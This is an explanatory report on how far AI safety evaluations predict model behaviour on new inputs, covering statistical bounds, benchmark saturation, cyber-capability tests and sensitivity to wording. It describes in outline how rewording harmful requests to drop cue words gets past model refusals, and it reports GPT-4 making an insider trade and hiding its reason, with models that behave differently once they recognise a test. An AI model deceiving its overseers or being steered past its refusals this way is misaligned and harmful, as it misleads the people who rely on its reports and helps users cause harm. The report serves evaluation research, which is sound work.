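# When Safety Evaluations Stop Predicting Model Behaviour on New Inputs

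## What does a safety evaluation say about inputs it did not contain?

In a safety evaluation, someone runs an AI model on a fixed set of inputs, scores its behaviour, and uses the result to judge how it will behave on untested inputs. AI companies cite these results when they release a model, outside auditors rely on them, and regulators have begun to write evaluations into their rules. The people who act on a result mainly care about the millions of other inputs that users will send, so the test's value depends on how well its result predicts the model's behaviour on those inputs.

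### Models, items and scorers

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers build one in stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an immense body of text. Post-training then shapes it for use. This stage includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Developers also try to teach the model refusal, which means declining certain requests, such as one for help with making a poison.

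A model learns from examples which requests to refuse, rather than following a rule that a programmer wrote. Researchers cannot yet reliably trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, so they usually find out what a model refuses by sending it requests and checking its responses.

An evaluation has three parts: a set of inputs, a way of running a model on them, and a rule for scoring what it does. One input together with its scoring rule is an item. The scoring rule can greatly change the result. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated five published safety tests into their prompts and their scorers (language models with instructions for judging replies) and ran every combination on 13 models. The scorer from one test, ForbiddenQuestions, counts almost any answer as a failure, and it rated 97% of the replies to that test's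 prompts unsafe. The scorer from JailbreakBench, which looks for specific harmful detail, rated about 12% of the same replies unsafe. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did, but this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small. Any failure rate, including those in the arithmetic below, therefore depends on the scorer used.

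### Three kinds of safety evaluation

Tests of dangerous capability measure whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes them as proxy tasks whose results developers compare with a threshold for severe harm. The proxy task can be far removed from the harm itself. Nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with a chatbot could build a biological weapon, so testers may check whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. A low score is reassuring, but a better prompt or better tools might have raised it.

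Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as whether it flatters, deceives, or gives dangerous medical advice to someone who asked in good faith. Bengio and colleagues call these tendencies propensities, to distinguish them from capabilities. For many propensities, the quantity of interest is how often the model shows them in ordinary use.

Tests of safeguards measure whether refusals, filters and other protections hold when somebody tries to get around them. The *Issue Brief* on pre-release evaluations from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these tests come after developers have added the protections, and recommends repeating them whenever the protections or the training data change or the model gains a new tool. Because attackers choose their inputs, safeguards can have an excellent average score on the test items and still fail against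 anyone who learns one phrasing that gets past them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in public use.

### Three steps from a score to untested inputs

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) treats a safety evaluation as an inference from test results to behaviour under conditions the test did not include. That inference has three steps, each of which rests on its own assumptions.

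The first step is to generalise from the items in the evaluation to others that the same process would have produced. If a team samples 500 requests from a large pool, for example, this means generalising to the rest of the pool. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify this step: the items are independent of the model, they are independent samples from a single source, and there are enough of them. The first condition is why evaluators want fresh inputs, meaning inputs that played no part in the model's training or its developers' choices. A held-out set is a batch of items that someone keeps out of training and development for this purpose.

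A safety evaluation may also be used to predict behaviour on other kinds of input, such as another language, a longer conversation, or a harmful request inside computer code. Any difference between the kinds of input in the test and the kinds a model later receives is a distribution shift, and testing more inputs of the same kinds does not help with it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", an invented word that applies to green things examined before some future date and to blue things examined after it. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they lead to different predictions about emeralds examined after that date. Similarly, a model that refuses all 500 requests may have learned to refuse harmful requests, or to refuse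 requests that contain words like "bomb" and "poison". If every item contains such a word, both rules produce the same results, and another 5,000 items from the same pool would not separate them. Predicting good results on new kinds of input means assuming that the rule behind the test results also covers them, and supporting that assumption requires items that deliberately vary the wording and the task.

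The remaining step is to generalise from the test setting to real use. Testers often query a bare model through an API, while users interact with a product that may add web search, filters and its own instructions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that access to search changes a model's output, and warns that tests which use only the API and score only accuracy can fail to show whether safety mechanisms work in the product. This step is sound only if such differences do not affect the behaviour in question and the model does not act differently because it recognises a test, a problem that *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) examines.

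Reynolds's main argument is that good evidence for each step separately may still fail to support the whole inference. Suppose one team finds that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and another finds that a filter catches 90% of harmful replies. Even if both studies are sound, we can't multiply their failure rates to conclude that one harmful request in a thousand gets through. The replies that reach the filter come from requests the model failed to refuse, probably because those requests were odd in some way, and the second team may have tested the filter on quite different replies.

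### What 500 clean results establish

Arithmetic can settle only the first step, which is to bound the failure rate on requests like those tested. Suppose a model refuses all 500 independent harmful requests in an evaluation. If its true failure rate on such requests is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. A model with a higher failure rate would refuse all 500 less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%.

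The same calculation for *n* items gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that they use it when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect, since a count of zero does not show that the drug is harmless. The rule also works for subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes this point about patients of different ages, and it matters just as much for AI. If only 50 of the 500 requests concern biology, the bound for biology is 3/50, or 6%.

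A rate of 0.6% would mean 6,000 failures in a million requests of the same kind. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test does not rule out 6,000. The test also gives little information about rates well below the bound, as the table shows. The table's last column follows Kaur.

| True failure rate | Failures in a million such requests | Chance that 500 items all pass | Items needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
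|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 61% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95% | 29,956 |

Clean results are still useful, and Kaur argues against critics who conclude that they are worthless. If someone thinks a model is equally likely to fail 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run on 520 items should cut their belief in the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If they are instead evenly split between one failure in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers their belief in the higher rate only to about 43%. Tests of ordinary size therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones, which include many of the catastrophic ones.

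A small test may help predict behaviour over a much larger number of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, then track how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries rises. The growth was regular enough to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method does not by itself forecast behaviour on a different kind of query.

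The zero-failure bound has the same limitation. If all 500 test requests are in English, 2% of the harmful requests from real users are in Welsh, and the model complies with every Welsh one, then its failure rate in use is at least 2%, more than three times the supposed maximum. Testing five million English requests without a failure would push the bound below one in a million, but the model would still comply with every harmful Welsh request. More generally, Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the test inputs to the real ones, a clean result places no upper limit on failures in use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical guarantees for AI agents working through multi-step tasks, similarly warns that its results hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

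Researchers can partly measure how far test inputs are from real ones. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and an attack test should look different from ordinary use. There is no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with.

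Near-duplicates weaken the bound even for inputs from the same source, because the formula assumes 500 independent trials. Test writers often start from a few templates and reword them. Suppose the 500 items are 20 templates in 25 wordings each. If the model treats all the wordings of a template alike, the test amounts to 20 trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 14%. Usually the overlap is only partial, and a standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 items per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 500 items count as about 147 and the bound is roughly 2%. Kaur regards this correction as a first approximation, but any positive correlation raises the bound.

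The failure rate also depends on whether one counts prompts or replies. The AI company Anthropic reported that an early model, Claude 2, gave a reply more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. The company had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts with such a reply. Users receive individual replies, and as Kaur points out, the failure rate per reply can't be calculated from the published numbers.

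### Decay and saturation

So far this section has treated the test, the model and the users as fixed. In practice all of them change, and an inference that was sound in one year can fail in the next. Evaluation decay is a fall over time in how well a test's score predicts behaviour on fresh inputs or in real use. The term excludes tests that never predicted either, which were bad from the start. Decay can enter at any of the three steps. Test items get into training data, users take up new kinds of request, or a developer connects the model to the web. Sometimes the thing the test is meant to measure changes. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hate speech, whose targets and coded terms shift while a fixed set of items keeps the old ones. The paper also notes that the field has no settled practice for retiring a test or for signalling that it is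 no longer useful.

A test is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. The next section covers how to measure this. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) stress in *EvalSafetyGap* that saturation makes small differences between scores hard to interpret but does not prove the test invalid. Unlike decay, which concerns the relation between the scores and something outside the test, saturation can be seen in the scores themselves.

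A test can saturate without decaying. In an invented case, a test contains 1,000 requests for help with writing fraudulent e-mails, and the five newest models each refuse between 996 and 999 of them. The test is useless for ranking the five. But every month the evaluator samples another 1,000 such requests from recent real traffic, and the models refuse them at the same rates as before, so the test score still predicts how often each model refuses these requests in real use.

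A test can also decay without saturating. For example, a test of medical advice gives current models scores from 55 to 85 out of 100, so it still separates them well. Two years ago, the higher-scoring models also gave better advice to real patients. Since then, some developers have fine-tuned their models on questions written in the style of the test. The model that now scores 85 does no better on fresh questions than the one that scores 60, and this can't be detected from the test scores alone.

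## What is a saturated evaluation, and what can it still show?

On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models in one recent comparison scored 99.2%, 99.0%, 98.3%, 98.2% and 98.2%. Only five problems separate the first model from the fifth. Whether a test is saturated depends on how large a gap luck alone could produce, though most people would call this one saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) turns this criterion into a formula and applies it to 60 benchmarks, which are published tests that many developers run so that people can compare their models.

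### The saturation index

The calculation starts with the five highest scores on a test's leaderboard, from the best, *s*₁, to the fifth, *s*₅. The gap *s*₁ − *s*₅ measures how far apart the leading models still are on the test.

The next step is to estimate the noise in that gap. A model that gets a fraction *s* of *n* items right would score slightly differently on another *n* items from the same source. The typical size of this chance variation, called the standard error, is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with its square root, so a 400-item test counts as if it had 20 items. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand items. With the full *n*, the largest tests would have almost no noise and would hardly ever count as saturated.

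Since the gap depends on two scores, its standard error combines the noise in both:

SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*^0.5)

Dividing the gap by SE gives *R*, and the saturation index is exp(−*R*²). The index equals 1 when the first and fifth models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to SE. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high and 0.9 or more very high.

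Suppose the best model scores 0.99 on a 400-item test and the fifth scores 0.97, a difference of eight items. The two values of *s*(1 − *s*) are 0.0099 and 0.0291, which add up to 0.039. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.044. *R* is then 0.02/0.044, or 0.45, and the index is 0.81, which counts as high saturation. Using 400 in the formula instead of 20 lowers the index to 0.02. The table also shows the other extreme, in which test size has no effect on the noise.

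| Number of items assumed | Standard error of the gap | *R* | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (*n*^0) | 0.197 | 0.10 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 20 (*n*^0.5) | 0.044 | 0.45 | 0.81 | High |
| 400 (*n*^1) | 0.0099 | 2.03 | 0.02 | Low |

The conventional statistical test treats a gap as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The gap in the last row passes that test, so the same quick look at a leaderboard can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a gap is real.

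Discounting *n* somewhat is reasonable, because near-duplicate items, wrong answer keys and small changes in the prompt all add noise that the simple formula misses. But the right discount differs from test to test, and taking the square root is severe. In the previous section's example, the correction for near-duplicates cut 500 items to about 147, whereas the square root would cut them to 22.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice matters by using the full *n* instead. Only 18% of the benchmarks kept their label on the five-label scale, although most of the others moved to a neighbouring label. The benchmarks' ranking by saturation barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank tests, but any count of "saturated" tests depends on an assumption about noise that can't be verified from leaderboard data.

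The labels also fit poorly with the conventional test. MATH-500 has an index of 0.92, which falls to 0.14, counted as low, when all 500 items are used. But the gap between the first and fifth models is then still only 1.4 standard errors, too small to be significant under the conventional test. *R*, with a defensible estimate of the noise, is a better guide than the label to whether two particular models differ.

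### Stuck at the ceiling or stuck below it

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both, the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart. Saturation also requires those scores to be near the test's ceiling, whereas scores on a stagnant test are further below it. Progress on a stagnant test may have stalled because the models share a weakness, which a new training method could remove, or because the test contains faulty items.

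The index can't distinguish the two because its formula uses the best observed score as the ceiling. Any tight cluster of leading models therefore counts as near the ceiling, whatever its scores. LiveBench, whose makers update its questions regularly, has an index of 0.99, higher than that of MATH-500, but its leading models cluster at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe this case as stagnation.

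A safety test can still be useful when it can't rank the best models. If the top five all refuse about 79% of harmful requests, the test shows a serious problem in every one. If they all refuse 99.5%, it gives their developers little to work on.

### Age, size and secrecy

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks. They took tests that appeared in at least five of 61 reports published by major developers between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, languages or coding, and only a few test safety. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60, with 14 rated very high. Given the formula, some of the 29 may be stagnant.

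Akhtar and colleagues state in their abstract that saturation rates increase with a benchmark's age. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. When they fitted a model that considered many benchmark features together, age had one of the two most consistent effects. The evidence that benchmarks saturate as they get older is therefore suggestive, but it comes from comparing different benchmarks at one time. Following each benchmark over the years would give better evidence.

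The other consistent effect was that larger tests were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula. If two tests show the same gap between their leading models, the larger test has less noise and so a lower index, whatever its items are like. The advice to use larger tests still holds, because more items let an evaluator separate models that are closer together.

Many evaluators keep their items private so that developers can't train on them. Surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, and they advise test makers not to rely on private items alone as a long-term defence. But they compared 56 public benchmarks with just four private ones. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate of private tests in general would run from about 7% to 93%. Privacy could then greatly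 reduce saturation or substantially increase it, so the result gives no reason to stop keeping items private. Privacy also keeps the items new to models, which is useful even if it doesn't delay saturation.

The paper reports that tests written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced tests of similar age, but it presents this finding as tentative too, because the crowdsourced tests were older on average.

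Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral, and say that convergence near the ceiling of a valid test may indicate "genuine task mastery". If a test checks whether a chatbot tells someone with symptoms of a heart attack to call an ambulance, everyone should want all models to score 100%. Saturation is a problem when the models have mastered only the test's items, or when the test is too small or too narrow to reveal remaining weaknesses. The scores look the same in all these cases, so an evaluator needs evidence from outside the test, such as results on new or harder items, to tell them apart.

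### When every model looks safe

High scores on tests of behaviour and safeguards are meant to indicate safety, so when such a test is saturated, every leading model looks safe. Stanford University's AIMS Lab keeps a database of AI tests that records whether each is saturated. Two of the saturated entries are safety tests with results from 81 models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes the first, whose 450 prompts pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe. A model can therefore fail by refusing too much or too little.

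The second, in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*, has 995 prompts from conversations in which people tried to get 12 versions of Anthropic's models to misbehave. The test reuses those prompts as a fixed set. A high score therefore shows that a new model resists attacks aimed at other models, but not that it would resist an attacker who watches its responses and tries something else.

A cluster of high scores can also hide large differences in risk. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, and gives 0.957 and 0.999 as examples of scores that look similar. If each item were scored pass or fail, the first model would fail 4.3% of items and the second 0.1%, a 43-fold difference. The real scores give partial credit for intermediate replies, so this ratio is only illustrative. The paper could still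 separate these models using item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for each item's difficulty.

The saturation index compares only the top five models, but safety evaluators often want to know whether a particular model is good enough, such as the chatbot a hospital can afford. A saturated test can still help with this as what Ulurmak and Kurban call a coarse filter. If nearly all current models refuse more than 95% of the requests in an old test and a new model refuses 70%, its developers have probably broken something. The same test would be a poor basis for choosing between two models that refuse 98% and 99%.

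On some safety tests, far fewer models score near the maximum. The same item response study found 19 models scoring between 0.95 and 1.00 on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, but none above 0.95 on AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench or WMDP-Bio.

### When a low score is no longer available

In tests of dangerous capability, a high score is the worrying result. Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* says developers had been relying on "safety-through-incompetence", the argument that a model must be safe to release if it can't do dangerous things. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told Transformer that companies implicitly used low scores to make this argument.

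A low score on a proxy test can help rule out danger because the proxy task is usually easier than causing the real harm. A model that fails a biology quiz, for example, probably can't guide someone through making a weapon. But a high score doesn't show that a model can do so, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Once the leading models all score near the top, the test can no longer rule out that they are dangerous.

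This was already happening when Transformer's article appeared. LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% at fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris, who researches evaluations, predicted that arguments from inability would fail within about a year.

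In cybersecurity they have now failed for some of the strongest models. OpenAI's safety rules set two levels of concern, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached it.

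Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score shows a high level of skill, but it can't establish whether Astra meets the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI therefore also asked experts to test Astra on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unreported flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

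OpenAI also worried that ExploitBench's flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, reports that the model scored 39.0% on the new version. That is far below its 100% on the original, but the newer flaws may be harder as well as less familiar, and the two scores don't show how much each difference contributed to the drop. Either way, the new version leaves room for higher scores, which the original no longer did.

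A test with a wide range of difficulty can leave room for higher scores for longer. The security company Irregular uses FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges involving real systems, grouped by how hard its designers expect them to be. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither score is close to 0 or 226, so the test measures the newer model's gain and can still register further gains.

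### A test that lasted for no models at all

The British government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release. To test cyber skills, it uses ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into on its own. A model completed a range for the first time in April 2026, but that network was small and weakly defended, and the institute had deliberately built a way in. The institute then made harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberate way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

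The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The solve rate thus went directly from zero to 100% between one model and the next. A single large task is more vulnerable to such a jump than Irregular's set of 226 graded challenges.

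The twelve successes are also weak evidence about other networks, because all the runs attacked the same range and are therefore repeated trials of one item. Twelve successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22% on Zero Energy itself, by the calculation in the previous section, and they set no limit on the failure rate for a different network.

The conditions favoured the models in some respects. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit what ordinary users can do, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than it had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that the institute can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than the range from April. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real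 company. But the institute also describes them as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than the range required. An evaluator trying to rule out serious cyber capability can no longer say that these models fail the hardest available range.

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late 2025 David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, had dismissed public cyber tests as "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI-based attack testing, so he has a commercial interest in free alternatives being inadequate. But the article also quotes a more general statement from Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026 that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

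The solve rate no longer separates the two Astra models, but other measurements from the same runs do. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A saturated score can therefore hide useful differences in how models reached it.

### Predicting harder tasks from solved ones

In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), researchers at LASR Labs and several other institutions investigated whether such differences can predict what a model will do on tasks that are still hard. They used transcripts, which are the full records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use during a test.

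The researchers simulated saturation with past data from science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity tests. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to make predictions about the next. An item counted as saturated if the three most capable models in the earlier group had all solved it. For each newer model, the researchers gave a prediction method only transcripts of saturated items that the model had answered correctly, so the score could not inform the prediction. The method then estimated the model's capability on the remaining, harder items.

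The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts for evidence of which solver is more capable. The researchers then use older models of known capability to convert many such comparisons into an estimate of capability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The paper's headline figure, a 5.3-fold reduction in error, comes from this comparison, but squaring exaggerates the improvement. On the capability scale itself, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.3.

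The baseline was also easy to beat, because its prediction for every new model was the average capability of the previous group. A forecast that models would keep improving at their recent rate would probably have done better, but the paper's main comparison does not include one.

Simpler uses of the transcripts were less reliable. The researchers tried predicting from measurable features such as length, from numerical summaries of the text, and from a judge's score for one transcript at a time. Some of these methods were significantly better than the baseline in a single field, but none was across all four. The time and cost figures from Zero Energy may therefore be a poor guide to which model would do better on a harder network, although they describe those runs accurately.

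Pairwise judging had a statistically significant advantage only in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps with tools. In science and mathematics its error was lower than the baseline's, but not significantly. When the researchers repeated the exercise on earlier groups of models in those two fields, the method did not improve on the baseline in four of ten periods.

The worst failure came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in the data. In mathematics, the squared error averaged 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judges underestimated every reasoning model, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Removing the long reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the error, but it remained far higher than for the other models, so the unfamiliar length of the text cannot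 have been the only cause.

In a test of dangerous capability, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. An evaluator who relied on this method would have underestimated models just as a new way of training suddenly made them more capable. The method did better with gradual progress. Its errors did not grow as new models further surpassed the best older ones, as long as the new models were of a similar kind.

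Developers often keep their models' reasoning private, which is a further obstacle for outside evaluators. Hiding the reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the squared error in coding, cybersecurity and science. But pairwise judging beat the baseline on coding for all six commercial models whose reasoning the researchers hid, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They have not tried the method on saturated tests of behaviour, where the transcripts would mostly be refusals and the evaluator would want to predict which model stops refusing under a new attack.

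## Does safe behaviour on a test carry over to new wording and new tasks?

A model that refuses every harmful request in a test may still comply when a user rewords one of those requests, or connects the model to other software and tells it to carry the request out. Researchers have tried both changes on many models, and safe behaviour on the original test items has often failed to carry over.

### One scenario in 201 wordings

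In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published a scenario that gives a model an incentive to commit insider trading, which means trading shares on confidential information. OpenAI's GPT-4 often made the trade and then hid its reason when questioned.

The Aithos Foundation, which studies how reliably AI systems make decisions, reused the scenario to test how much a model's behaviour depends on wording. Its write-up, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, describes 200 rewordings of the published prompt: 50 much shorter, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. The foundation ran the original and every rewording 100 times on each model, about 20,000 runs per model, and recorded the violation rate, the share of runs in which the model made the illegal trade. The models fell into four patterns.

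| Pattern | Models | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal throughout | Claude Sonnet 4 | Zero in every length class |
| Rising with length | LLaMA 2 | Higher for longer prompts; the published prompt was like others of its length |
| Broad peak | Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 | Highest on the published prompt and rewordings of similar length |
| Sharp peak | Qwen 3, LLaMA 3.3 | Near zero on much shorter prompts; on the published prompt, about 31% for Qwen 3 and over 85% for LLaMA 3.3 |

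On much longer prompts, Qwen 3's rate fell back to a very low level. The write-up is inconsistent about LLaMA 3.3 on those prompts. One passage reports near-perfect refusal, while others report rates that were lower than on the published prompt but still high, and that varied widely between rewordings.

Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 did worse on the published prompt than on many of its rewordings, so a well-known test item can make a model look too dangerous. Evaluators usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will do better on a published item than on fresh ones. LLaMA 3.3 would appear to commit insider trading nearly always if tested only on the published prompt, and almost never if tested only on the short versions. Which result is closer to the truth depends on how people would describe such a situation to the model in practice, which the experiment did not measure.

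The foundation suspects that Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 were trained on the published prompt, and that this created a narrow blind spot. Both models' training data is more recent than the prompt, which is consistent with this explanation. But Claude Haiku 3 should not have been trained on the prompt, and its violation rate was also highest on it. The foundation acknowledges this and suggests that the prompt's particular length, structure and framing may be effective at producing the bad behaviour.

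That alternative is quite plausible, because researchers tend to publish a scenario when it has made a model misbehave. The 200 rewordings were not selected this way, so the original would probably have a higher violation rate even if no model had ever seen it. Qwen 3 also did about as badly on rewordings of similar length, which suggests that the exact published words were not the cause. A much shorter version has to omit something, possibly the details that put the model under pressure to trade. A direct test of the exposure theory would require training two copies of a model, one with the prompt in its data and one without. The foundation did not do this, so its data show that wording matters a great deal, but not whether contamination, the presence of test items in training data, contributed to the difference.

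Wording also affects whether models wrongly refuse harmless prompts. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) studied these refusals using about 10,000 prompts, grouped by intent and phrased differently within each group. Models sometimes accepted one phrasing and refused a close paraphrase, but the overall rate of wrong refusals does not show this inconsistency. For example, a model that refuses every phrasing of one harmless question in ten has the same overall rate as a model that refuses one phrasing in ten of every question. Rephrasing a refused question would usually get an answer from the second model but not from the first.

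### Cue words and near-duplicates

Similar problems appear in tests much larger than a single scenario. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) analyses AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. More than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench or a test derived from them.

Golchin and Wetter counted the most common words and phrases in the two collections and found many that make a bad intention obvious. Some are alarming in themselves, such as "steal" or "commit identity theft". Others use ordinary words that become alarming in a harmful request, such as "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely write like this because such language makes a refusal more likely, but they provide no measurements of how attackers write.

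The tests are weak whether or not that claim is true, because a model can score well on such items by reacting to the cues alone. When Golchin and Wetter reworded the requests to remove the cues but keep the intent, models that had refused nearly all the originals complied with most of the reworded versions.

AdvBench and HarmBench also contain near-duplicate items. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of each pair of items in a collection and counted an item as a near-duplicate if its similarity to any other item reached a chosen threshold. For comparison, they took equally large samples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's items were near-duplicates, compared with just over 6% of the GSM8K sample. The share was much lower in HarmBench, at 16%, but still higher than the 3.5% in its GSM8K sample.

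AdvBench's format may explain part of its poor result. Most of its items are one-sentence instructions with similar openings, which can get high similarity scores even when they ask for different harms, whereas mathematics problems can each describe a different situation. But format is a less convincing explanation at stricter similarity thresholds. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 items had a near-identical partner at 0.95, and more than 11% still had one at 0.99.

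Such repetition makes a perfect score less informative. If AdvBench's 520 items amounted to only 100 distinct requests, the upper bound on the failure rate for a model that refused them all would be 3% instead of about 0.6%.

### Do models keep their order on newly written items?

Another way to check a test is to write new items with the same purpose and see whether the models rank in the same order. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) introduces a system that does this automatically. To test safety, it turns records of real AI incidents into harmful requests, discards those that fail its validity checks, and favours those on which models disagree. The researchers compared 24 models' results with the same models' positions on aiXamine, a leaderboard of older, fixed tests.

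They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0.

For safety, τ was −0.016. The rankings agreed on only about 49% of pairs, no better than chance, but this result depended on which of the old tests were counted. The aiXamine safety score averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two pass the model's replies through filters that look for harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670, or agreement on about 84% of pairs.

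Two of the nine tests could have such a large effect because all 24 models had averages within about 14 points of one another. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored only about 42% on one of the filter tests. If another model scored 95% on it, that test alone would put Qwen 3.5 about six points behind in the average. The five Qwen 3.5 models took the bottom five places on the old leaderboard, but places three to six, with a tie, on the new test.

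The large rank changes in *SSP-Bench* are based on this mixed average. GPT-4o, for example, falls from seventh to twenty-second. The paper reports a mean change of 6.95 places, but its table of 24 models gives about 8.6. Two unrelated rankings of 24 models would differ by 8 places on average, so the rank changes add little information beyond the lack of correlation. They don't show how far a model would fall if only the items in a refusal test changed.

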